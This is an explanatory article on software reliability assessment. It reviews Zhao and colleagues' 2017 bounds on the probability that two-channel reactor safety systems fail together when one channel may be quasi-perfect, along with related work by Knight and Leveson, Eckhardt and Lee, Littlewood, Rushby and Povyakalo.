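# Xingyu Zhao and colleagues on the reliability of two-channel safety systems with a quasi-perfect channel

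## Two-channel safety systems and why their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

Some safety systems stay idle until they are needed, such as a reactor's shutdown system, which must act when temperature, pressure or coolant flow leaves the safe range. Because a failure at that moment could be catastrophic, engineers often fit two systems that can each do the job, and regulators want to know how likely it is that both will fail together. In 2017 Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and David Wright, all of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University London, proposed a way to put an upper limit on that probability. Their paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which Zhao worked on as a doctoral student, appeared in volume 158 of the journal *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. It covers systems in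 which one channel is complex and surely contains faults, while the other is so simple that it may contain none, or may be so nearly fault-free that no difference would ever be seen.

Engineers call the arrangement a 1-out-of-2 system. Either channel alone can bring about the safe state, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes the one at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, with extensive self-testing and management of redundant hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure rate no worse than one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less,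 and does not depend on software. Below, channel A is the complex channel and channel B is the simple one.

A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety system must act. For a reactor, it is the whole course of events from the departure from safe operation to shutdown, not a single cycle of the control loop. Long stretches of normal running separate demands, so it is reasonable to treat successive demands as independent. Demands differ in kind (for example, a slow loss of coolant or a sudden pressure spike), and the *operational profile* is the set of probabilities that each kind arises in use. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a channel or system fails on a demand picked at random according to that profile.

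### How far testing can go

The obvious way to estimate a pfd is to simulate many demands and count the failures. A channel with a pfd of p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent demands without a failure. To rule out a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse with 99% confidence, a tester needs about 46,000 consecutive demands without a failure, which takes about a month at one simulated demand a minute. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of such testing at a pfd of about 10⁻⁴.

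Safety cases sometimes require much higher reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite a pfd of 10⁻⁹ claimed for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed for Britain. By the same calculation, supporting this figure through testing would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands, or nearly 9,000 years at one a minute. Running the tests on many machines in parallel would take less time, but the simulated demands must still match the operational profile, and the tester must be able to tell a right response from a wrong one. Even a slight doubt about either condition is far larger than the claimed one-in-a-billion probability of failure.

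A figure of 10⁻⁹ therefore has to come from combining more modest claims, as it did for the UK EPR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records that EDF and AREVA first claimed probabilities of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for two computer-based platforms. The regulator's assessor thought these would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate, since nuclear standards normally limit claims for a computer-based system to 10⁻⁴. The companies changed the two claims to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² and added a third, non-computerised system with a claim of 10⁻³. Both sets of figures multiply to 10⁻⁹. The regulator's technical contractors noted that multiplying such figures requires first establishing that the systems are independent and diverse enough, and the assessor left the companies with an open action to justify the figures "independently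 and in combination".

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Two copies of the same program do not fail independently, because they share every design fault. The usual remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams build the channels in the hope that they make different mistakes. The diverse flight control systems of Airbus aircraft offer some encouragement, with a very long operating record and apparently no critical failure. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that very careful engineering alone could explain that record.

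### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. (The idea dates from 1978 and has lately attracted new experiments because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.) Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The programs had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company.

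Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated cases, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, a version of which had already gone through several million cases in an earlier project. Zhao and colleagues, who base some of their illustrative numbers loosely on this experiment, give the number of tests as 10⁷ in a footnote, but the original figure is 10⁶.

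Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, based on their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Under independence, their test statistic would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred, but it was 100.51.

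The shared mistakes were ordinary ones. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. They also could not attribute the coincidences to the programmers having been taught at the same university, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities.

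The programs in the experiment were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, they all solved a single problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a program with several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson said themselves that the result might not carry over to other applications, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. Despite its limits, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the general assumption that separately developed programs fail independently. An assessor who wants to multiply two pfds therefore needs a reason beyond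 separate development to believe that the channels of the particular system fail independently.

### Demands that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had by then worked out why programs written by independent teams should be expected to fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) starts from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. It measures the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the share of those programs that fail on x. θ may be zero on most inputs and sizeable on a few hard ones.

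Now pick two programs at random, separately, and give both the same randomly chosen demand. The chance that a given one fails is the average of θ over the operational profile, written E[θ]. On a particular demand x the chance that both fail is θ(x)², so over all demands it is E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product a naive assessor would use. The second is never negative, and is zero only if θ is the same for practically every demand. Although the programmers in this model work independently, their programs do not fail independently, because both programs face the same demand and demands vary in difficulty.

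Multiplying the two channels' pfds can greatly understate the chance that both fail. Suppose 99% of demands are easy, so that no program fails on them, and on each of the remaining 1% one program in ten fails. The average pfd of a single program is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and multiplying two such pfds gives 10⁻⁶. The true chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times greater. If A has failed, the demand must be a hard one, so the chance that B also fails rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

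Redundancy still helps here, since the pair fails ten times less often than one program alone. But the assessor can no longer say how much it helps. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated how much the independence assumption matters for systems that take a majority vote. They assumed a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable and an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per version. Getting the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would then take five versions under the independence formula, but seventeen under their own model. They had no data on real distributions of θ, so the figure of seventeen depends on their guess.

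The model also describes averages over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs might have faults in quite different places and never fail together. If two different development processes produce the channels, demands that are hard for one may not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby give the formula for that case, from earlier work by Littlewood and Douglas Miller. The system's pfd is pfdA × pfdB plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both kinds of program. Testing each channel thoroughly gives an assessor the two pfds but not the covariance. Testing directly for independence is also unlikely to work when the claimed failure probabilities are very small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify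 assuming independence at such levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A second difficulty is easy to confuse with the first. When a coin is known to be fair, the result of a toss is still uncertain. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and no amount of study removes it. If the coin may be bent, the probability of heads is also uncertain. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the observer's lack of knowledge, and many tosses will reduce it.

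An assessor of a safety system faces aleatory uncertainty about which demand comes next and epistemic uncertainty about the true value of each channel's pfd. The dependence that Eckhardt and Lee described is aleatory, so it would remain even if the assessor knew both pfds exactly. In practice the assessor does not know them, and the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also be dependent. If channel A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust channel B less too.

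### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round the aleatory problem for systems like the one at Sizewell by asking whether channel B can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel *perfect* if its pfd in its operating environment is exactly zero. A perfect channel never commits a critical failure, but it need not meet every line of a detailed specification, which may itself be wrong. Claiming perfection is hopeless for 100,000 lines of code, but at least arguable for a very simple channel that engineers have analysed exhaustively. The probability that B is not perfect, pnpB, is the chance that a program built for this task, by this kind of team and process, has at least one demand on which it fails.

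Their result is that, if the values of pfdA and pnpB are known,

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pfdA × pnpB.

The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once their probabilities are fixed, unlike a failure of A and a failure of B. Whether B is perfect was settled when its developers finished it, before any demand arrived. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail and may well make an imperfect B more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether B is perfect.

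The bound is *conservative*: if its assumptions hold, it never understates the system's pfd. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the bound gives no credit for a B that is very reliable but imperfect. With a pfdA of 10⁻³ and a pnpB of 10⁻², the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, and the assessor does not need to know the covariance. To reach the 10⁻⁹ of the UK EPR with a channel A at 10⁻⁴, the practical limit of testing, pnpB would have to be 10⁻⁵. Only one in 100,000 programs developed in the same way as B could then contain a fault that matters, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would support that claim.

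Even for more modest targets, the bound requires values for pfdA and pnpB that no assessor knows for certain, and beliefs about the two may be linked. Zhao and colleagues start from this problem and replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a weaker requirement that the pfd be no greater than some chosen tiny number.

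## The bound on system failure when one channel may be nearly fault-free

No amount of operating experience can confirm that channel B is perfect, because a program that has run for years without failing may have a pfd of zero or one too small to have caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, considered this problem for a developer who supports a claim of perfection with a record of earlier products that were built in the same way and never failed. Engineers had scrutinised those products and seen them run for a long time without trouble, but the products could still have contained faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggested a weaker claim, that the pfd of such products is either zero or very close to it, and called this "quasi-fault-freeness".

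Zhao and colleagues renamed the idea quasi-perfection and applied it to two-channel systems. In their notation, ε is the highest pfd a quasi-perfect channel may have, and pnqpB is the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect. They used quasi-perfection partly because, in their earlier work, long runs of failure-free tests had hardly raised confidence in perfection, since a tiny pfd explains such runs just as well.

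### Choosing ε

Perfection is appealing partly because, as Bertolino and Strigini (1998) pointed out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, a system's chance of surviving any number of demands is at least the probability that it is perfect. Quasi-perfection offers nearly the same assurance over a limited lifetime, provided that ε is small enough for the number of demands in that lifetime.

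Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 demands. For a 99% chance of no failure, (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ must be at least 0.99, which makes ε about 10⁻⁴. Systems that face many more demands need a far smaller ε. Bertolino and Strigini consider a type of airliner with 400 aircraft in service, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights. By the same 99% standard, ε would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹. For their other example, a car model that makes three billion trips, it would be about 3 × 10⁻¹².

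Unlike a perfect channel, a quasi-perfect channel may also stop being quasi-perfect at a new site where the same kinds of demand arise in different proportions, because its pfd depends on those proportions.

### Two urns

Zhao and colleagues describe their model as drawing balls from two urns. Each ball in urn A represents a demand the system could face, and urn A holds all such demands. A ball is black if channel A fails on that demand and white otherwise. The operational profile sets each ball's chance of selection, so the chance of drawing a black ball is pfdA.

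Urn B holds every program that B's development process might have produced for this task, given teams of similar competence and the same engineering practices. A black ball in urn B is a program that is not quasi-perfect, and the chance of drawing one is pnqpB. Building channel B is a single draw from urn B, while each demand on the system is a new draw from urn A.

Urn B is harder to accept than urn A, since a developer builds one program, not an endless series of them. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) distinguishes two meanings of "probability of perfection". It can mean the share of perfect programs in the urn, which is a fact about the development process, or an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. The bound derived below holds for both meanings, and Zhao credits Povyakalo with the first proof for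 a particular program. Records of similar products are evidence about the urn, but safety-critical software seldom has many similar products. The evidence about a particular program comes from tests and proofs of the program itself.

The 2017 paper uses the urn. In its examples, an assessor who is 95% confident that pnqpB is below 10⁻² is 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the programs the process might produce would not be quasi-perfect.

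### Deriving the bound

Suppose for now that the assessor knows both pfdA and pnqpB. The system fails only when both channels fail, and channel B is either quasi-perfect or not.

Zhao and colleagues assume that if B is not quasi-perfect, it fails whenever A does. Littlewood and Rushby made the same assumption for an imperfect B. The system therefore fails whenever A fails and B is not quasi-perfect. These two events are independent, so the probability that both occur is pfdA × pnqpB.

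Channel B is quasi-perfect with probability 1 − pnqpB, and in that case it fails on a random demand with probability at most ε. The system fails only if B fails, so this case contributes at most ε(1 − pnqpB) to the probability of system failure. The bound assumes no benefit from channel A here, because all of B's rare failures might occur on demands where A also fails.

Adding the two contributions gives the paper's Theorem 1:

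P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ ε(1 − pnqpB) + pfdA × pnqpB.

As in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, the independence is between a failure of A and the status of B, not between failures of the two channels. When ε is zero, quasi-perfection becomes perfection and the bound reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's, pfdA × pnpB.

Because the channel is claimed to be only possibly quasi-perfect, rather than possibly perfect, the bound can never fall much below ε. With the reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴, a pfdA of 10⁻³ and a pnqpB of 10⁻², the bound is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, about eleven times the bound of 10⁻⁵ for a possibly perfect channel with the same pfdA and a 10⁻² probability of not being perfect. A channel can therefore be good enough to last the reactor's lifetime but not good enough to support a claim of very high reliability for the system. A smaller ε lowers this limit, but fewer programs will meet the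 stricter standard, so pnqpB rises. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could look for the ε that gives the most favourable result.

### When the assessor knows neither number

In practice the assessor has only beliefs about pfdA and pnqpB, and has to average the bound over them. The average of the product is

E[pfdA × pnqpB] = E[pfdA] × E[pnqpB] + Cov(pfdA, pnqpB).

The covariance measures how far the assessor's two beliefs move together. It is positive if bad news about A would also lower the assessor's trust in B. Calculating it requires a joint probability distribution over both unknowns, which Zhao and colleagues think assessors would find very difficult, if not impossible, to supply.

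Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, developed a method for the case where channel B may be perfect. It needs only the assessor's marginal beliefs, meaning beliefs about each unknown taken alone. Of all the joint distributions consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that is worst for the system. Zhao and colleagues extended this approach to quasi-perfection.

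Their running example sets ε at 10⁻⁷. The assessor is 95% confident that pfdA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pnqpB is below 10⁻². The assessor's *doubt* about each bound is therefore 5%, written dA = dB = 0.05.

The worst case can be found on a square with pfdA along the bottom and pnqpB up the side, each running from zero to one. The assessor's bounds on the two quantities divide the square into four rectangles. Within each rectangle the system's failure probability is greatest at the top right corner, so the worst case puts all of that rectangle's probability there. The mean failure probability is highest if the assessor's doubts about the two bounds overlap completely, so that the assessor is wrong about B whenever the assessor is wrong about A.

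In the running example, both bounds hold with probability 0.95, and the system's pfd is then at most 1.99 × 10⁻⁷. With the remaining probability of 0.05, both unknowns equal one, so channel A fails on every demand, no program in urn B is quasi-perfect, and the system always fails. The mean pfd is 0.95 × 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05 (Theorem 2).

The assessor could have said as much about channel A alone, so by this calculation the second channel adds nothing. People can claim a pfd of 10⁻⁵ but cannot honestly claim a doubt of 10⁻⁵, and the smaller of the two doubts dominates the bound. Weaker claims held with less doubt give a better bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 99% confident that pfdA is below 10⁻³ and 99.9% confident that pnpB is below 10⁻¹. Their formula then bounds the mean at about 2 × 10⁻³, although they print 1.1 × 10⁻³.

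### Saying more to get a better mean

Few assessors would believe that a well-tested channel fails on every demand. Littlewood and Povyakalo report hearing assessors say they are confident of one figure and *certain* of a much weaker one. Suppose the assessor in the running example is also certain that pfdA is below 10⁻³ and that pnqpB is below 10⁻¹. The worst corner of the square then moves from (1, 1) to (10⁻³, 10⁻¹), and the bound on the mean drops to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ (Theorem 3). Channel A alone would have a bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so adding channel B now lowers the bound by a factor of eleven.

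Moving from perfection to quasi-perfection makes this bound slightly worse, by about 10⁻⁷. The later result looks like an improvement because Littlewood and Povyakalo printed 10⁻⁵ for the matching example with perfection, but they made an arithmetic error, and their formula gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. Any gain has to come from quasi-perfection being easier to support with evidence.

The bound in Theorem 3 depends heavily on the assessor being certain of the ceilings. If the assessor kept a doubt of just one in 100,000, the worst case would put that probability at the corner where the system always fails. This would add 10⁻⁵ to the mean, about twice as much as everything else in the bound. Zhao and colleagues argue that the ceilings are cautious, since someone who is 95% sure of a 10⁻⁵ bound may reasonably rule out a figure a hundred times worse. That may be how engineers think, but ruling out the worse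 figure entirely is a much stronger claim than a 95% bound.

A simpler argument gives a result within a factor of three of Theorem 3's. The system is never worse than channel A, whose pfd is certainly below 10⁻³, and the assessor's beliefs imply that the mean of pnqpB is at most 0.0145. Multiplying these two bounds and adding ε gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhao noted in his thesis that this kind of reasoning gives very similar results for a particular program, and called this disappointing.

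Theorem 4 is for an assessor who can state a mean and a standard deviation for both pfdA and pnqpB. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of their product even when how they depend on each other is unknown. If each standard deviation is less than four times its mean, the average of pfdA × pnqpB is less than 17 times the product of the two means.

The penalty for not knowing the dependence between beliefs can be much smaller. In an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo, the assessor supplies a complete smooth distribution for each unknown, with means of 4.76 × 10⁻⁴ for pfdA and 4.74 × 10⁻³ for pnpB. If the beliefs were independent, the mean of the product would be 2.26 × 10⁻⁶, and the inequality raises this only to 3.75 × 10⁻⁶. The bound in Theorem 2 is poor because the assessor has not said how bad the values could be beyond the 95% mark. A smooth distribution fills that gap by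 giving almost no probability to very bad values, but the assessor needs some reason to accept that part of it.

In Theorem 5 the assessor gives the 95% bounds and adds that the mean of each unknown is no greater than its bound. For the running example, the resulting bound on system failure is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues present this result as better than Theorem 2 and worse than Theorem 3, but it is of no use here. The system cannot fail more often than channel A, and the assessor has already said that the mean of pfdA is at most 10⁻⁵, so the system's mean probability of failure is also at most 10⁻⁵. Theorem 5 is of no use for the same reason whenever the bound on pfdA is well below the bound on pnqpB.

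Littlewood and Povyakalo had obtained a much lower bound, 2 × 10⁻⁶, from the same beliefs about a possibly perfect channel, but their proof contains an error. Those beliefs are consistent with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ that pfdA and pnpB both equal one, which alone puts the mean above 2 × 10⁻⁶. The proof in the 2017 paper accounts for such cases.

### A confidence bound instead of a mean

The assessor can also put a confidence bound on the system's pfd. If both of the 95% bounds hold, Theorem 1 puts the system's pfd below 10⁻⁷ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 1.99 × 10⁻⁷. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most 0.05 + 0.05, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident in this bound (Theorem 6). About half of the figure comes from ε, and the corresponding bound for perfection is 10⁻⁷.

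An assessor with several bounds for each channel can combine them in different ways. Suppose the assessor of the running example is also 99% confident that pfdA is below 10⁻³ and 99.9% confident that pnqpB is below 10⁻¹. The assessor can then be 94.9% confident that the system's pfd is below 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, and 98.9% confident that it is below about 10⁻⁴.

The bound on the mean, 0.05, is about 250,000 times the 90% confidence bound, though both follow from the same two statements. A 90% bound puts no limit on how bad the system may be in the remaining 10% of cases. The mean averages over all cases, so a 5% chance of a system that always fails adds 0.05 to it, however good the system is otherwise. The worst cases also differ: the mean is highest when the doubts about A and B coincide, while the confidence is lowest when they never coincide, because their probabilities then add up to 10%.

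The right result to use depends on the assessor's question. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that the mean is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand, but it does not directly give the chance of surviving a lifetime. In the worst case behind Theorem 2, the system either always fails or almost never does, so its chance of surviving 100 demands is about 95%. Treating the mean of 0.05 as a known pfd would give 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A confidence bound suits a safety case that carries uncertainty through to its final claim about the whole plant, although Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that doing so could be very difficult in a complex case.

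### Would assessors supply even this much?

A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that the simplification would help in practice, and Zhao and colleagues printed the objection. The reviewer asked why assessors who will not commit to a full distribution would commit to points on it when they may face legal consequences, since "the consequences of errors in judgment would be the same."

Zhao and colleagues accept that the assessor's task is still hard, but maintain that it is much easier than before, because the assessor states a couple of percentiles instead of a joint distribution and need not say anything about dependence. The assessor can also be more cautious by stating a weaker bound, which is harder to do with a whole distribution. Zhao and colleagues regard these beliefs as the minimum that could support a usable claim. They say an assessor who cannot supply them should decline to make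 a claim, which they call the "safe and honest option".

This answers the worry about difficulty well but does little for the worry about liability. It also works better for the confidence bound than for the mean. Two percentiles are enough for Theorem 6, but on their own they give a mean of 0.05. To get a useful mean from Theorem 3, the assessor has to declare certainty about the ceilings, and an assessor who fears legal consequences may well be less willing to sign that than a percentile.

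Zhao and colleagues defend their method partly by comparing it with existing practice in safety cases. Some assessors assume that the channels fail independently. Others accept that the failures are dependent but argue that the pfd claimed for each channel is very conservative, so the product of the two must be conservative as well. Zhao and colleagues object that this compares unlike things, since nobody can show that the caution in the two figures is enough to offset the dependence between the failures.

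The earlier example of easy and hard demands supports them. Each program there had a pfd of 10⁻³, and two of them failed together with probability 10⁻⁴. If an assessor claimed a more conservative pfd of 5 × 10⁻³ for each channel and multiplied the two, the result, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, would still be four times too low. In a separate paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo tried to formalize this kind of argument by asking the assessor for a probability that the channels are "not worse than independence".

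The informal argument does work when channel B may be perfect. If the assessor is sure that the figures for pfdA and pnpB are both pessimistic, their product is an upper bound on the system's pfd, and the pessimism does not have to offset any dependence between failures.

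## What failure-free testing adds and where the inference breaks

To use these bounds, an assessor needs evidence about pnqpB. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests in which channel B never fails, but such a run is weak evidence that B is exactly perfect.

### Why confidence in perfection stalls

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who makes two statements about a program before testing it. For example, the assessor might give a 50% probability that the program is perfect and a 5% probability that its pfd is 0.001 or worse. The assessor does not say how the remaining 45% is distributed between perfection and a pfd of 0.001.

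Tests change these beliefs through Bayes' theorem, which weights each possible pfd p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a program with that pfd passes n demands. Many prior distributions (complete sets of beliefs held before testing) fit the two statements. To be conservative, Zhao and colleagues choose the one that leaves the least confidence in perfection after the tests. It puts the unassigned 45% at a pfd just above zero, too small for any amount of testing to detect.

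Let θ be the probability of perfection (unrelated to the θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model) and α the probability that the pfd is y or worse. After n failure-free demands, the confidence in perfection is at least

θ / [1 − α + (1 − y)ⁿα].

The tests eliminate only the bad programs counted in α. In the example, 1,000 failure-free demands raise the confidence from 50% to 51.6%, and an endless failure-free run would raise it only to θ/(1 − α), or 52.6%. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence cannot exceed 94.7%.

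An assessor who could rule out every pfd between zero and 0.001 would go from 50% to 99.995% confidence that the program is perfect after 10,000 failure-free tests, but nobody could justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues also tried assuming that beliefs about imperfect programs follow a curve from the Beta family, a flexible set of smooth curves between zero and one. This hardly helped, because some of these curves concentrate probability next to zero. When they allowed only curves with a single peak, 100,000 tests raised the confidence from 50% to 97.8%. But the curve behind that figure gives an imperfect program only about a 0.2% chance of a pfd below 10⁻⁶, so the choice of curve nearly rules out the possibility that caused the stall, an imperfect program with a tiny pfd. Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator might reasonably refuse such an assumption.

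### How quasi-perfection removes the stall

If the claim is only that channel B is quasi-perfect, a pfd of 10⁻¹² no longer contradicts it. The claim is false only if the pfd is above ε, and enough testing will reveal a pfd that high.

In their 2017 paper, Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to urn B, the collection of programs that B's development process might have produced. A share θ of these programs is perfect, and a share α has a pfd above y. The rest have pfds either between zero and ε or between ε and y. If we ran every program on n random demands and discarded those that failed, channel B would be among the survivors, because it has passed its tests. The assessor wants to know what share of the survivors is not quasi-perfect.

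In the worst case, the programs between ε and y all have pfds just above ε, so that as many as possible survive. Those in α sit just above y for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues also give no credit for programs that are quasi-perfect but not perfect, which makes the result more cautious and spares the assessor from estimating their share. The probability that a surviving program is not quasi-perfect is then at most

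G = 1 − θ / [θ + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − θ − α) + (1 − y)ⁿα].

As n grows, both powers and G shrink towards zero. The slower power, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is still 0.90 when n is a tenth of 1/ε. It falls to 0.37 at 1/ε and to 0.00005 at ten times 1/ε, so the tests have little effect until n passes about 1/ε.

The method still needs some belief in exact perfection. If θ is zero, G equals one however many tests B passes. Giving credit for the imperfect but quasi-perfect programs would not help, because in the worst case their pfds are exactly ε while those of the unacceptable programs are just above it. Testing cannot distinguish the two groups, so passing more tests would again not raise confidence. For testing to help, some programs must have pfds clearly below ε, though not necessarily zero. If θ were instead the share of programs with a pfd of 10⁻⁹ or less, 99% of them would handle ten million demands without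 failing, and the result would hardly change.

### From channel B to the whole system

The assessor does not know θ or α, but G falls when either rises, so a lower bound on each is enough. If the assessor has 5% doubt about each lower bound, Theorem 7 gives at least 90% confidence that pnqpB is no greater than the value of G calculated from them. Theorem 8 then puts this G into the confidence bound from Theorem 6. If PA is the assessor's upper bound on pfdA, the system's pfd is below

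ε(1 − G) + PA × G,

and the doubts about pfdA, θ and α add up. With 5% doubt about each, the confidence is at least 85%.

Zhao and colleagues work through an example with an ε of 10⁻⁶ and a PA of 10⁻⁴. They assume that at least 7.4% of the programs have pfds above 0.001368, and they try two lower bounds for θ. The numbers are loosely based on the Knight and Leveson experiment, and Zhao and colleagues call them merely illustrative. The table compares the resulting bounds on the system's pfd with those from the earlier perfection model, all at 85% confidence.

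| Lower bound on θ | Failure-free demands | Quasi-perfection | Perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2222 | 10³ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2222 | 10⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2222 | 10⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 10³ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 10⁷ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The perfection model's bound does not improve between 10⁵ and 10⁷ tests. With the lower θ, the quasi-perfection model's bound improves by a factor of about 75 over the same range. With the higher θ, the perfection model gives the lower bound at 10⁵ tests, but the quasi-perfection model does at 10⁷. Both models are conservative, so the assessor can use whichever bound is lower.

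At 10⁷ tests, the quasi-perfection bound has almost reached ε, its lower limit in this example. Running that many tests at one demand a minute would take 19 years. With fewer tests, a larger ε can give a tighter bound. For a θ of 0.2222 and 10⁵ tests, an ε of 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the bound from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The method requires the assessor to be confident that at least a minimum share of the programs is bad. Bad programs rarely survive testing, so the larger their share of the imperfect programs, the fewer imperfect programs survive. After 10⁷ tests, this statement is not worth making, because setting the lower bound on the share, α, to zero raises the system bound only from 1.014 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.016 × 10⁻⁶. A lower bound of zero is certain to hold, which removes one of the three doubts and raises the confidence to 90%.

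### What the same tests show about channel B alone

Zhao and colleagues compare their results with the perfection model, but an assessor could also ignore channel A, since the system never fails more often than channel B. By the usual testing formula, ten million failure-free demands show with 99% confidence that B's pfd is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. This bound is less than half the 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ that Theorem 8 gives for the whole system at 85% confidence.

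The two kinds of confidence differ because the testing formula uses no prior beliefs. A Bayesian calculation from the same starting point favours channel B alone even more. Suppose the assessor keeps only the belief that θ is at least 0.2222 and assumes that every imperfect program has whichever pfd gives the worst result. A program that has handled n demands without failing then fails on the next one with probability at most about 0.66/n. The bound is 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ after 10⁵ tests and 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ after 10⁷, with 95% confidence. Theorem 8 gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ for the same numbers of tests.

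Theorem 8 does worse because it combines two worst cases that cannot both be true. In the formula for G, the unacceptable programs have pfds just above one in a million, so they often survive the tests. In Theorem 1, the same programs fail whenever channel A fails, which may be once in 10,000 demands. A program that failed that often would almost certainly not survive ten million demands. The bound is still conservative, but it ignores much of the evidence from the tests.

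In this example, the two-channel calculation is better than the calculation for channel B alone only up to roughly 10,000 tests. It is most useful when there are few tests and other evidence strongly suggests that B is perfect. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 tests, Theorem 8 gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, while channel B alone gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

### Popov's critique

Peter Popov, of the same research centre, examined the worst-case assumption that an imperfect channel B fails whenever A fails. In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) asked what an assessor who accepts this assumption would have to believe. Popov expressed the assumption as a joint prior distribution for the pfds of A, B and the system, then updated it with test results for both channels.

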